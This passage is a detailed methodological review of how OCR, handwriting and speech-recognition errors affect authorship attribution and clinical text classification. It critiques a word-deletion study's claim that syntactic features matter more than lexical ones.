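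Eder plotted these results as curves and did not give a failure point for each language. An expanded version of the study, published in 2013, added Ancient Greek and other types of features. Franzini, Kestemont and colleagues (2018) report in *Attributing Authorship in the Noisy Digitized Correspondence of Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm* that tolerance in the expanded study varied between languages, but that even 20% damage did not significantly reduce performance.

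However, short lists were less accurate than long ones on clean text, so a researcher who uses a short list to cope with bad scans gives up some accuracy from the start.

### Why frequent words tolerate random damage

Eder's explanation is that the most frequent words are short and so less likely to contain a damaged letter. If each letter is replaced independently with probability p, a word of L letters stays intact with probability (1 − p)ᴸ.

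| Letters replaced | "of" | "the" | "which" | "parliament" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

But at 20% damage even "the" loses about half its occurrences, so short length cannot be the whole explanation. The z-scores also matter, because Eder damaged every text at the same rate. The frequency of "the" fell by about half in every text, and so did the mean and standard deviation, which left the z-scores almost unchanged.

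The remaining variation is random, and it affects rare words far more than common ones. If a novel contains "the" 6,000 times, about 3,070 occurrences survive, give or take 40. If it contains "parliament" 20 times, about two survive, though the number could easily be one or four. A list of 3,000 words includes many rare words like "parliament", and Delta gives each of them as much weight as "the".

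Another of Eder's experiments supports this account. Eder added random noise to the table of word frequencies instead of damaging letters, scaling the noise to how much each word's frequency varied between texts. This reversed the results. Short lists were now sensitive, while the longest still worked with noise about as large as the natural variation. Noise that is equally strong for every word tends to average out over a list of 3,000 words but not over one of 100. Long lists are therefore fragile when damage falls mostly on the rarer words, but not in general.

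Eder also replaced whole words with words drawn at random from the collection. Performance declined gradually in the three modern languages, whatever the length of the list. In Latin, it remained fairly good even with 40% of the words replaced, and Eder did not explain why.

### Character sequences compared with words

A damaged word keeps some of its character sequences, as "passwrod" did, so errors should harm attribution less when it uses character sequences than when it uses whole words. Juola and colleagues tested this on 98 disputed texts across 13 attribution problems, ranging from student essays to Elizabethan plays and Latin poems. They replaced up to 20% of characters at random and compared their results with an earlier study's, which had used words. The table gives the average percentage of correct attributions per problem.

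| Characters replaced | Four-character sequences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| 2% | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 46.0 |
| 20% | 51.8 | 44.4 |

Character sequences were more accurate than words throughout, but lost slightly more accuracy at 20% damage. Their advantage came from higher accuracy on clean text rather than greater tolerance of errors. The two studies also compared texts differently, as one used an average profile of each author and the other used individual documents, so small differences between their results mean little.

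The figures above use cosine distance, which compares the proportions of the sequences in two texts. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in frequency, did better on clean text but was much more sensitive to errors, especially with long sequences.

Juola and colleagues then tested real OCR by turning the texts into page images, compressing the images to lower their quality, and running commercial OCR software on them. The software got only 1 to 3% of characters wrong, even at fairly heavy compression. With four-character sequences and cosine distance, attribution accuracy was 59.4% at both the best image quality and half quality, no worse than on the originals. However, the pages were clean and modern, and every text went through the same process.

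### When short words fail more often

When letters are damaged independently, short words are more likely than long ones to stay intact. Software that recognises whole words may instead misread short words more often. Alessandro Vinciarelli found this in *Noisy Text Categorization* (2005), which used the Reuters news articles from the previous section. The study took 200 test articles from the ten largest topics, copied out by hand, and ran them through a handwriting recogniser. Vinciarelli also simulated OCR by changing 2 to 10% of characters at random. The classifiers were SVMs trained on clean articles.

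Vinciarelli compared the ordinary word error rate with a "term error rate" that leaves out function words. In the simulated OCR, the term error rate was higher than the word error rate because random damage affected long content words most. The handwriting recogniser, which could output only words from a list of 20,000, misread short words more often than long ones. Its term error rate was lower than its word error rate because many of the errors were in function words.

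Errors in function words are harmless to a topic classifier but would be the most damaging kind for Delta, so Eder's results may not apply to character recognition software that makes them.

Topic classification held up well overall. Word error rates ranged from about 10% to 50%, but average precision on the 200 articles stayed between about 85% and 95%. The SVM ranked the articles by score for each topic, and average precision is the mean precision at successive levels of recall. Up to a recall of 70%, the differences from clean text were not statistically significant. On the full test set of 3,299 articles, which had only simulated errors, the losses became large once recall passed 50 to 60%. Training on text with the same error rate made almost no difference, and Agarwal and colleagues later found much the same at moderate rates of misspelling.

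The handwritten articles nevertheless gave worse results than the simulated OCR. Vinciarelli attributes this to false evidence, because the recogniser, like the speech recogniser in the previous section, replaced words it misread with other real words, which random damage rarely does. On the 200 articles, accuracy depended more on how few false words a transcript contained than on how many correct words it kept. Real OCR falls somewhere between simulated OCR and handwriting recognition, since it produces both non-words such as "tlie" and real words such as "fame".

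### Attribution from real scans

Hill and Hengchen tested attribution on the eighteenth-century books. They scored each page on how well its OCR words matched the keyed ones, and the average F1 score was 0.77. They took samples of 1,000 to 10,000 words from the 25 authors with the most documents and tried to identify the author of each sample with Delta and two other classifiers. The features were the 100 to 500 most frequent words, word pairs or three-character sequences.

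The table covers only the tests in which the keyed sample led to the right author. It shows the percentage of those tests in which the OCR version of the same sample did too.

| Words in sample | F1 65–70% | 70–75% | 75–80% | 80–85% | 85–90% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 76 | 87 | 94 | 90 | 91 |
| 2,500 | 69 | 81 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| 5,000 | 70 | 87 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
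| 10,000 | 74 | 91 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 98 |

These figures somewhat overstate the performance loss, because they leave out tests in which the OCR sample was right and the keyed one wrong.

Once character recognition reached an F1 of about 75 to 80%, longer samples improved attribution more than cleaner text did. A 10,000-word sample at 70–75% did as well as a 1,000-word sample at over 90%. At 65–70%, however, extra length hardly helped. This may be because more text averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

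Real OCR errors also seem to do more harm than Eder's random letter replacements. With 20% of letters replaced, fewer than half of English words remain intact, yet attribution with Eder's short lists sometimes lost no accuracy. In the scanned books, roughly a quarter of the correct attributions were lost when about two thirds of the words still matched. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in author, period and length.

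One likely cause is the long s. The letter "s" was the only one that made a word significantly more likely to be misread. Printers generally did not use the long form at the end of a word, so "is" and "his" were misread less often than "so" and "such". Random errors would lower the counts of all these words by similar amounts.

### Errors that differ between authors

Eder deliberately did not study collections in which some texts are more damaged than others. Such uneven damage could mislead attribution of the *Federalist Papers*, for example. According to Juola and colleagues, "the" made up 8 to 13% of Madison's words and 7 to 11% of Hamilton's. Suppose "the" makes up 10% of an essay by Madison, and a bad scan damages 10% of its letters at random. The rate then falls to 7.3%, which is below Madison's range but within Hamilton's. If all the essays had the same damage, both ranges would shift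 together, and the word would still help tell the two men apart.

Franzini and colleagues studied letters by the brothers Grimm in three versions: a manual transcription, the OCR text of a printed edition, and the output of handwriting recognition software. In the OCR version, the median letter had over 91% of its words correct. The handwriting software made more errors, and more on Jacob's writing than on Wilhelm's. The software also left out or merged words in some short letters, which lowered their measured vocabulary diversity. Jacob had the more diverse vocabulary in the manual transcriptions, so such errors could make the brothers' writing look more alike than it was.

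A book's printing date can have a similar effect. Printers stopped using the long s around 1800, so OCR software that cannot read it will turn "so" into "fo" in an author's early editions but not in later ones. A classifier could then separate two authors by the age of their books. Hill and Hengchen found no relationship between a book's date and its OCR accuracy, but their collection covered only the eighteenth century. Genre may also matter. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an error detector trained on both administrative and literary documents because their OCR errors differ.

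Authorship attribution can still work when recognition errors affect some texts more than others. Franzini and colleagues could tell Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's letters apart even when the training and test letters were digitised by different methods. OCR text was a reliable substitute for manual transcription, but handwriting recognition made misattribution significantly more likely. They report that attribution was better than chance once more than about 20% of a text was clean, though chance is already 50% with only two candidates.

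## How far word deletion moves lexical and syntactic features

Deleting words shortens a text, unlike misspelt words and misread letters, which mostly leave its length unchanged. Many linguistic features depend on length. Novikova and colleagues deleted 20 to 80% of the words in speech transcripts and film reviews and measured how much 59 features changed. Lexical features generally changed more than syntactic ones. The difference probably comes partly from the shorter texts and partly from the full stops, which the deletions left in place.

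They chose deletion because Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, had found that deleting words harmed a dementia classifier more than inserting or substituting them did.

### Two speech collections and one of film reviews

DementiaBank contains recordings and transcripts of people aged 45 to 90 describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene from a standard test for aphasia. It has 180 samples from 117 people with Alzheimer's disease and 229 from 93 healthy people, because many participants repeated the task within about a year.

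AphasiaBank has 428 speech samples from 301 people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows brain damage, and 246 from 192 healthy people. Both groups described pictures, told stories and talked freely.

The third collection consists of 500 IMDB film reviews, half positive and half negative. Novikova and colleagues drew them at random from a standard set of 50,000 to match the small size of the two medical collections. The classifier has to identify Alzheimer's disease in the first collection, aphasia in the second and the reviewer's opinion in the third.

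### Entropy and conditional entropy

Many of the 37 lexical features are counts, such as the number of words, different words, and "sophisticated" (relatively rare) words. The researchers also counted bigrams and trigrams, which are sequences of two and three neighbouring words. Other features are versions of the type-token ratio, and five are entropies.

Three of the five are the ordinary entropies of a text's words, bigrams and trigrams. If a text has N such items and none repeats, the entropy is log₂ N, so it depends only on the length of the text. The other two are conditional entropies, which take into account the one or two words before each word:

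H_cond = −Σ (freq(c, w) / N) log₂(freq(c, w) / freq(c))

Here freq is the number of times a sequence occurs in the text, and N is the total number of bigrams or trigrams. In the trigram version, c is a pair of words and w is the word that follows it. If a pair occurs only once or always precedes the same word, freq(c, w) = freq(c), and the pair contributes nothing because log₂ 1 = 0. The value therefore comes entirely from pairs that recur with different words after them.

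### Syntactic measures and the D-Level scale

The 22 syntactic features come from Lu's L2 Syntactic Complexity Analyzer. Fourteen are averages or ratios, such as mean length of clause, clauses per sentence and dependent clauses per T-unit. The other eight are counts used to calculate them, such as the number of clauses. The analyser parses each sentence and then searches the resulting tree for patterns that mark a clause, a T-unit or a particular kind of phrase.

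Novikova and colleagues also rated sentences on the D-Level scale, which orders sentence types roughly by the age at which children learn to produce them. In *How Complex Is That Sentence?* (2006), Covington, He and colleagues revised the scale so that every sentence gets a score. Level 0 is a simple sentence, level 2 has coordination ("He sang and jumped"), and level 3 has a finite clause as its object ("He said that John met Mary"). Level 5 has an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "when", level 6 has a complex subject, and level 7 combines more than one of these structures.

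Covington and colleagues score an incomplete sentence only on the words the speaker utters. "Mary did", in reply to "Who said that John came to the party?", therefore counts as level 0, although the full answer would be level 3. A low average D-Level can mean that a speaker uses simple sentences or leaves sentences unfinished, and deleting words can also lower the average. The D-Level is not on the list of 59 features, so it apparently served only to compare the collections.

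### Complexity before any deletion

The table gives selected averages for the unaltered texts.

| | DementiaBank | AphasiaBank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words occurring only once | 58% | 32% | 64% |
| Word entropy (bits) | 5.42 | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| Trigram entropy (bits) | 6.55 | 9.19 | 7.54 |
| Trigram conditional entropy (bits) | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Mean length of clause (words) | 7.45 | 5.42 | 9.24 |
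| Mean length of sentence (words) | 8.77 | 6.01 | 21.42 |
| Clauses per sentence | 1.21 | 1.08 | 2.35 |
| Sentences at D-Level 0 | 63% | 74% | 26% |
| Sentences at D-Levels 5 to 7 | 14% | 11% | 52% |

The film reviews have by far the most complex sentences, as expected of the only written texts. AphasiaBank has the simplest sentences but the highest entropies, so Novikova and colleagues call it the most lexically complex collection. They suggest that people use a more varied vocabulary when they talk freely.

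Text length is at least as likely an explanation. Between 92 and 99% of the trigrams in the three collections occur only once, so trigram entropy is close to log₂ N, where N is the number of trigrams in a text, and can be used to estimate length. The estimates are about 94 trigrams for a typical DementiaBank sample, 186 for a film review and 584 for an AphasiaBank sample. Longer texts have higher entropy and repeat more of their words, which fits AphasiaBank's low share of words occurring only once.

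### The shifts after deletion

At each level, a program removed the given share of words at random from every text. Novikova and colleagues recomputed each feature as a z-score and averaged the z-scores separately for all lexical and all syntactic features. The table gives the average shifts in standard deviations.

| Words deleted | DementiaBank, lexical | DementiaBank, syntactic | AphasiaBank, lexical | AphasiaBank, syntactic | IMDB, lexical | IMDB, syntactic |
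|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.85 | 1.31 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 0.31 |

Lexical features moved further than syntactic features in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the paper reports the overall difference as statistically significant. It also states that the difference appears in each collection, but this is only partly true of AphasiaBank, where syntactic features moved further at 20% deletion and the two feature types tied at 40%.

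At 80% deletion, lexical features shifted about five times as much as syntactic features in the film reviews, but only 1.4 times as much in DementiaBank. At 20% deletion, the two shifts were nearly equal in DementiaBank, and few real transcripts would lose much more of their words than that.

The shifts in AphasiaBank are probably small partly because z-scores are relative to the spread of the unaltered texts. AphasiaBank mixes several speaking tasks, healthy speakers and several types of aphasia, so its unaltered texts probably vary more, which makes the z-score smaller for the same loss of words.

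### A transcript at three lengths

Novikova and colleagues illustrate the lexical shifts with a healthy speaker's description of the Cookie Theft picture. Its trigram conditional entropy falls from 0.24 to 0.11 when 20% of the words are deleted, and to 0.03 at 60%. The paper does not report the other rows below, which come from a count of its printed transcripts that treats "he's" as one word. Root TTR, one of the 37 features, is the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words.

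| | Original | 20% deleted | 60% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 143 | 115 | 59 |
| Different words | 81 | 71 | 41 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Root TTR | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Trigram conditional entropy (bits) | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The formula explains the fall in the last row. In the original, "on the" occurs three times, before "sink", "driveway" and "floor". Each of the three trigrams contributes (1/N) log₂ 3, and with about 141 trigrams they add up to 0.034 bits, a seventh of the total. At 20% deletion, deletion has removed "the" from two of the three phrases, leaving "on sink" and "on driveway". "On the" occurs only once, before "floor", so that trigram contributes zero.

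Deletion sometimes adds to the entropy instead. The original transcript has "the boy is" twice, and "the boy" contributes nothing to the entropy because the same word follows it each time. In the shortened transcript, these become "the boy reaching" and "the boy standing", so "the boy" now contributes a little. But deletion removes far more recurring pairs than it creates.

This makes the feature hard to interpret. Novikova and colleagues treat low conditional entropy as a sign of repetitive text, because repetition makes the next word predictable. Here, conditional entropy falls because the text repeats fewer pairs of words. The same problem affects the comparison of collections, where the film reviews have the lowest value (0.09) although they have the highest share of words that occur only once.

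### How much of the shift is text length

The three versions of the transcript differ only in which of the speaker's words were recorded. The speaker's vocabulary and style are the same in all three, but every feature in the table changes. Some of this change would occur in any text that was shortened.

Deleting a share p of the words shifts the average z-score of a plain word count by −pμ/σ, where μ is the mean number of words per text and σ is the standard deviation. If the mean were 100 words and the standard deviation 50, 80% deletion would give a shift of −1.6, whichever words the program removed. That is about as large as the lexical shifts in DementiaBank and the film reviews.

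At least 14 of the 37 lexical features and 8 of the 22 syntactic features are raw counts over the whole text. Some lexical features also nearly duplicate each other, because the list has separate entries for distinct tokens, word types and different words. Root TTR and "corrected TTR" differ only by a constant factor, so their z-scores are identical. The lexical average therefore counts nearly the same change several times.

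The pattern of the shifts also suggests an effect of text length. A count falls in proportion to the share of words deleted, and the syntactic shifts in DementiaBank are almost exactly proportional, at 0.30, 0.62, 0.94 and 1.31 for the four deletion levels. The entropy of a text in which nothing repeats falls by 0.32, 0.74, 1.32 and 2.32 bits at the same levels, so each further deletion lowers it by more than the last. The lexical shifts, which combine counts and entropies, grow more than proportionally in all three collections. A change in length would be enough to produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

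Researchers who study language learning and language disorders have long known about this problem. Kapantzoglou, Fergadiotis and Auza Buenavides (2019) found that the type-token ratio was the worst of four measures of children's vocabulary diversity because its scores varied systematically with length (*Psychometric Evaluation of Lexical Diversity Indices in Spanish Narrative Samples*). Root TTR does not solve the problem, since Kyle, Eguchi and colleagues found it unreliable across texts of different lengths in language learners' speech (*Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*).

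Both studies support two alternatives. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a fixed-length window through the text, calculates the type-token ratio at each position and averages the results. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) reads through the text until the ratio falls to a threshold, usually 0.72, then starts again from the next word. The score is the average length of these stretches, so more varied vocabulary scores higher. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010) found that MTLD was the only measure tested that did not vary with text length. Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* concluded that measures solve the text-length problem if they reduce all texts to the same length.

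Novikova and colleagues mention MTLD but do not include it. They include a few measures based on samples or segments of 50 words, such as the average type-token ratio of successive segments. Text length should have little effect on these measures while enough words remain, but deleting 80% of a DementiaBank description of about 100 words leaves only about 20, less than one segment. MTLD would not have helped at that level either. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, applies MTLD only to samples of at least 100 words because it is unstable on very short texts.

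A control could separate the effect of text length from the effect of damaged wording. Cutting off the last 20% of each text shortens it as much as deleting 20% of its words at random, but leaves nearly all sentences intact. If both methods changed the lexical features equally, the change would come from length. Novikova and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Whether opposite shifts cancel

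In the transcript above, deletion raised the type-token ratio and lowered the number of different words. The published formula adds signed z-scores, so opposite shifts like these could cancel out. If one feature rises by one standard deviation and another falls by one, their average shift is zero even though both changed a lot.

Most of the lexical features fall when words are deleted, so signed averages for that group should be negative, but every average in the table is positive. The researchers must have dropped the minus signs, and the paper does not explain how.

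The AphasiaBank shifts of 0.10 and 0.15 are much too small for the researchers to have dropped the sign of every text's z-score. Even unaltered texts would then have averaged about 0.8, assuming a normal distribution, because most texts lie some way above or below the mean. The researchers probably averaged over the texts first, then dropped the sign either for each feature or for the whole group. Only in the second case could increases in some features have cancelled decreases in others, and the features may then have moved much further than the table suggests.

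In the film reviews, the average syntactic shift falls from 0.35 at 60% deletion to 0.31 at 80%, although the texts are far more damaged. Mean sentence length alone must drop from about 21 words in the original reviews to about 4 at 80% deletion, since the full stops remain. The average may be so low because increases in some features cancel decreases in others. But the fall could also occur without cancellation, because single features can change direction as more words are deleted. In another DementiaBank transcript in the paper, clauses per sentence rises from 1.1 to 1.22 at 20% deletion and then falls to 1.0 at 40%.

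That rise comes mostly from the loss of a one-word sentence, rather than a change in grammar. The original transcript has ten sentences, one of which is just "okay", and averages 1.1 clauses per sentence, so it has 11 clauses. Deleting 20% of the words happens to remove "okay", which leaves 11 clauses in nine sentences, or 1.22 per sentence.

### Full stops and sentence boundaries

"Okay" was unusual, because a full stop in the printed transcripts normally survives as long as any word of its sentence does. At 40% deletion, the first speaker's "the window has draw withdrawn drapes" is reduced to "the", which still counts as a sentence. Random deletion of 80% of words would remove every word of a 21-word sentence less than 1% of the time, so the number of sentences in the film reviews hardly changes. A six-word sentence, the average length in AphasiaBank, would vanish 26% of the time. This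 difference may help explain why the syntactic features changed least in the film reviews.

The full stops also help the parser by marking where each damaged sentence ends. Novikova and colleagues attribute the robustness of syntactic features to the grammar itself. In their example, "the plate she is drying in her left" became "the plate she drying in her left", and they say both versions have the same number of clauses. But a clause is usually defined as having a finite verb, and "drying" alone is not one, so the second version has one fewer clause.

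Balagopalan and colleagues found further evidence that deletion affects syntactic features. In the same DementiaBank transcripts, 18 features tracked the number of deletions more closely than the number of insertions or substitutions. Fifteen of these described syntax or discourse organisation, and only three described vocabulary. This is compatible with the previous finding because it concerns which type of error a feature responds to, not how much the feature changes.

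Speech recognisers often output no punctuation, so a program must first guess where the sentences end. Chen and Zechner (2011), in *Computing and Evaluating Syntactic Complexity Features for Automated Scoring*, measured how much this harms automated scoring. Human raters had scored recordings from an English practice test for non-native speakers, and a statistical model predicted these proficiency scores from 17 syntactic features, some of them from Lu's analyser. The table shows how well the model's predictions for 52 speakers correlated with the human scores.

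| Transcript | Boundaries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Marked by people | 0.49 |
| Human | Clauses detected by a program | 0.22 |
| Human | Sentences detected by a program | 0.17 |
| Speech recogniser | Clauses detected by a program | −0.03 |
| Speech recogniser | Sentences detected by a program | −0.01 |

In the second and third rows, every word is as the human transcribers wrote it. Wrong boundaries alone cut the correlation by more than half, even though the sentence detector had a reasonably good F1 score of 0.78. With only 52 speakers, correlations of about 0.2 are hard to distinguish from zero. The recogniser's transcripts had a word error rate of 50.5%, and the syntactic features computed from them had no detectable relationship with the scores. These correlations cannot be compared directly with the z-scores above, which measure feature shifts, but they suggest that syntactic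 features would have been considerably less robust if word deletion had also removed the full stops.

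## Which feature changes cost the classifier accuracy

When Novikova and colleagues deleted words, lexical features changed more than syntactic ones, but the researchers concluded that the syntactic changes harmed classification more. Their main evidence is a regression with only four data points per fit. The changes in the two groups of features were also closely correlated, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. Other experiments could, but nobody appears to have run one on these texts.

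### The regression

The researchers trained four classifiers on the features using ten-fold cross-validation: they trained on nine tenths of the texts and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating until every tenth had been tested. They repeated this with 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the words deleted, training and testing at the same deletion level each time.

They then fitted this equation:

ΔF1 = α · Z(syntactic) + β · Z(lexical)

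ΔF1 is the change in F1 at a given deletion level, and the two Z values are the average shifts from the previous section's table. The coefficient α is the change in F1 for each standard deviation of syntactic shift, and β is the same for lexical shift. The ratio α/β serves as a measure of the importance of syntactic shift relative to lexical shift.

| | DementiaBank | AphasiaBank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
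| Syntactic importance divided by lexical importance | 1.80 to 1.98 | 2.17 to 2.44 | 3.74 to 7.15 |

The strongest version of the conclusion is that a shift in syntactic features lowers F1 more than an equal shift in lexical features, whether the texts are picture descriptions, free speech or film reviews. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that syntactic features have "more predictive power". If this is right, someone building a classifier for error-prone transcripts should worry more about anything that disrupts clauses and sentences than about changes in vocabulary measures, even though those measures change more.

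Balagopalan and colleagues, an overlapping team, had similar results in earlier work. When they repeated their DementiaBank experiment on a second speech dataset, deletions again hurt classification most. Of the 39 features more closely associated with deletions than with other errors, 31 described syntax or discourse organisation. But this association is with the number of deletions, so it doesn't show whether the features are linked to the classifier's mistakes.

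### P-values and two changed predictions

Novikova and colleagues also ranked the features by p-value, and lexical features came first in that ranking. Each p-value comes from comparing one feature's values in the two classes, such as patients and healthy speakers. It is low if chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

Fraser, Rudzicz and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic speech recognition in the diagnosis of primary progressive aphasia*, used p-values to choose features for detecting a degenerative disease that mainly affects language. For each feature they calculated Welch's t:

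t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m, s and n are each group's mean, standard deviation and number of speakers. The ten features with the lowest p-values were kept.

The ranking and the regression can both be right, because they measure different things. A p-value reflects how well one feature separates the classes by itself, which is closer to the usual meaning of "predictive power" than α is. On that reading, the ranking fits poorly with the paper's title. But the ranking is also weak evidence that lexical features are more predictive. They make up 37 of the 59 features, so they would fill about six of the top ten places if all features were equally good. Near-duplicates such as root TTR and corrected TTR also take up two places with the same information. Fraser and colleagues note that t-tests on single features miss interactions between features.

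The paper also prints two DementiaBank transcripts, both included in the previous section, whose predicted label changed after deletion. At 20% deletion, trigram conditional entropy fell in one and clauses per sentence rose in the other. Nearly all the other features changed at the same time, so we can't conclude that a lexical change caused one error and a syntactic change caused the other.

Suppose a text has a score of +1.0, and its label changes if the score falls below zero. Lexical changes lower the score by 0.7 and syntactic changes lower it by 0.6, so the new score is −0.3 and the label changes. Either set of changes seems to be the cause if we undo it, because the old label returns, but not if we apply it alone, because the label stays the same.

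Retraining also gave the classifier different weights at each deletion level, so a text's label could change partly because the other texts had changed.

### Two predictors that rise together

To estimate α and β separately, a regression needs cases where one feature group shifted much more than the other. Deletion provides almost no such cases, because both shifts grow with the number of missing words. The correlation between the two groups' published shifts is 0.997 in DementiaBank, 0.988 in AphasiaBank and 0.78 in the film reviews. It is lower in the reviews mainly because their syntactic shift falls slightly between 60% and 80% deletion.

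The paper does not include these correlations or the following test, which uses the paper's DementiaBank shifts. Suppose F1 fell by 5, 10 and 15 percentage points at the first three deletion levels. The table shows the least-squares coefficients, in points of F1 per standard deviation, for four possible F1 losses at 80% deletion.

| Loss at 80% deletion | Syntactic (α) | Lexical (β) | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|
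| 20 points | 22.2 | −4.9 | negative |
| 21 points | 16.8 | −0.6 | negative |
| 22 points | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 23 points | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.7 |

A one-point difference in F1 determines whether syntactic features look three times as important as lexical features or less important than them. DementiaBank has 409 samples, so one point corresponds to roughly four transcripts. Rerunning the random deletion on the same words, or splitting the data into ten different parts, could easily change F1 by that much.

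The published ratios vary much less than this. In DementiaBank they range only from 1.80 to 1.98, which may mean that F1 fell in a similar pattern for all the classifiers. But the regression for every classifier used the same four pairs of shifts, so the similar ratios are not independent evidence that the regression divided the loss correctly.

### The effect of scale

A second problem would remain even if the estimates were exact. When two predictors account for the same loss, the one that changes less has the larger coefficient. If F1 falls by 10 points while lexical features change by two standard deviations and syntactic features by one, the loss per standard deviation is 5 points for lexical features and 10 for syntactic features. The ratio is 2, even though there is no evidence that the syntactic changes did more harm.

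How large would the ratios be from this effect alone? The paper does not include this calculation either, but its shifts are enough for a rough answer. Assume that F1 falls in proportion to the share of words deleted, and fit each group by itself without an intercept. With L for the loss, the coefficient is

b = Σ(Z · L) / Σ(Z²)

The size of the loss cancels out of the ratio, so L can simply be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For the syntactic features in DementiaBank:

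b = (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.6 + 1.31 × 0.8) / (0.30² + 0.62² + 0.94² + 1.31²) = 1.920 / 3.074 = 0.62

For the lexical features, the same steps give 2.576 / 5.572 = 0.46. The ratio is 1.35.

| | DementiaBank | AphasiaBank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic coefficient, fitted alone | 0.62 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Lexical coefficient, fitted alone | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Ratio | 1.35 | 1.61 | 3.62 |
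| Published ratio | 1.80 to 1.98 | 2.17 to 2.44 | 3.74 to 7.15 |

The calculation uses no classifier results, yet it ranks the three collections in the same order as the published ratios. The film reviews have the highest ratio because their syntactic features moved least. Differences in scale could therefore produce the pattern, but this doesn't prove they did. The published ratios are also higher than the calculated ones, by at least a third in the two speech collections.

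Another way to allow for scale is to multiply each published coefficient by the shift it applies to. At 80% deletion, the syntactic terms together are then 1.3 to 1.4 times as large as the lexical terms in DementiaBank, 1.2 to 1.3 times in AphasiaBank and 0.7 to 1.4 times in the film reviews. The syntactic terms are relatively larger at lower deletion levels. So syntax still has somewhat more weight in the regression after this adjustment, if the coefficients can be trusted.

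### Shifts that retraining can repair

Matched training makes α and β even harder to interpret as losses in accuracy. Z measures the average change in the features, and a retrained classifier can correct for a change that all texts share. It cannot recover a lost difference between the classes, which Z does not measure. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) similarly distinguishes between performance lost because the feature values have changed and performance lost because their relationship to the label has changed. Deletion may lower the number of clauses for everyone, or it may make patients and healthy speakers more alike.

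Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that training on damaged transcripts can recover a substantial amount of accuracy. They added simulated recognition errors to transcripts and tested many error rates and classifiers. Average accuracy was 65.7% with training on clean transcripts and 70.7% with training on transcripts as damaged as the test ones. The advantage was fairly consistent for distinguishing patients from healthy speakers, but not for distinguishing two forms of the disease.

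In Novikova and colleagues' experiment, retraining had already removed any such loss, so the average shifts may indicate little more than how much text was missing.

### Restoring one group of features

A more direct experiment would calculate all the features from both the original and the damaged text, then mix the two sets. One test would combine lexical features from the damaged text with syntactic features from the original, and another would do the reverse. Testing a classifier trained on clean text on these mixtures would show which changes mislead it, while retraining it on each mixture would show which changes destroy information.

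Suppose F1 is 80 with clean features, 74 with only the lexical features damaged, 71 with only the syntactic features damaged, and 68 with both damaged. The separate losses of 6 and 9 points add up to 15, but the joint loss is 12. This can happen when the classifier mislabels some of the same texts under either kind of damage, because adding the separate losses counts those texts twice. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, average the loss from each kind of damage over the possible orders. Syntactic damage lowers F1 by 9 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 7.5. Lexical damage lowers it by 6 or 3, so its share is 4.5, and the two shares add up to the joint loss of 12.

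*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) applies Shapley values in this way to deployed models. The original version of a changed input is usually unavailable after deployment, so the method pairs each new input with a similar one from before the change. An experimenter who deletes words does not need this step because they have the original text.

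The researchers also tested a shortcut that attributes the loss to any feature that the model relies on and whose distribution has shifted. They corrupted images in eight ways, such as adding fog, and checked whether the features each method identified were the ones whose shift actually changed performance. For images of clothing, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.82 for their method and between −0.01 and 0.09 for the shortcut. A list of important features with large z-scores may also be a poor guide to what caused a text classifier's loss.

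Restoring features can produce combinations that no real text could have. For example, a list might combine the word count of a 143-word transcript with sentence lengths from its 59-word version. Because the classifier was trained on real texts, its output for such a combination may be arbitrary.

Any such division of the accuracy loss also has a limited meaning. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2022) shows that the same loss can call for different explanations depending on how the data arise. In its example, a linear model predicts y from x, and its error grows by the same amount whether a change in y has altered x or a change in x has altered y, so the loss alone doesn't show which happened. With word deletion the cause is known, but it changes both groups of features at once. Saying that syntactic changes reduce accuracy more can therefore only describe which inputs the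 classifier needs, since no deletion changes a text's syntax without also changing its words.

### Shuffling, removing and isolating a group

Other methods measure how much a classifier depends on a group. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, compare several of them:

- Permutation importance is the increase in error when one shuffles a group's values among the texts. All the features in the group move together, so each text receives another text's complete set of, say, syntactic values.
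- Leave-one-group-out importance is the increase in error when one removes the group and retrains the model.
- Leave-one-group-in importance is the reduction in error when one trains on that group alone, compared with always guessing the average or the most common class.

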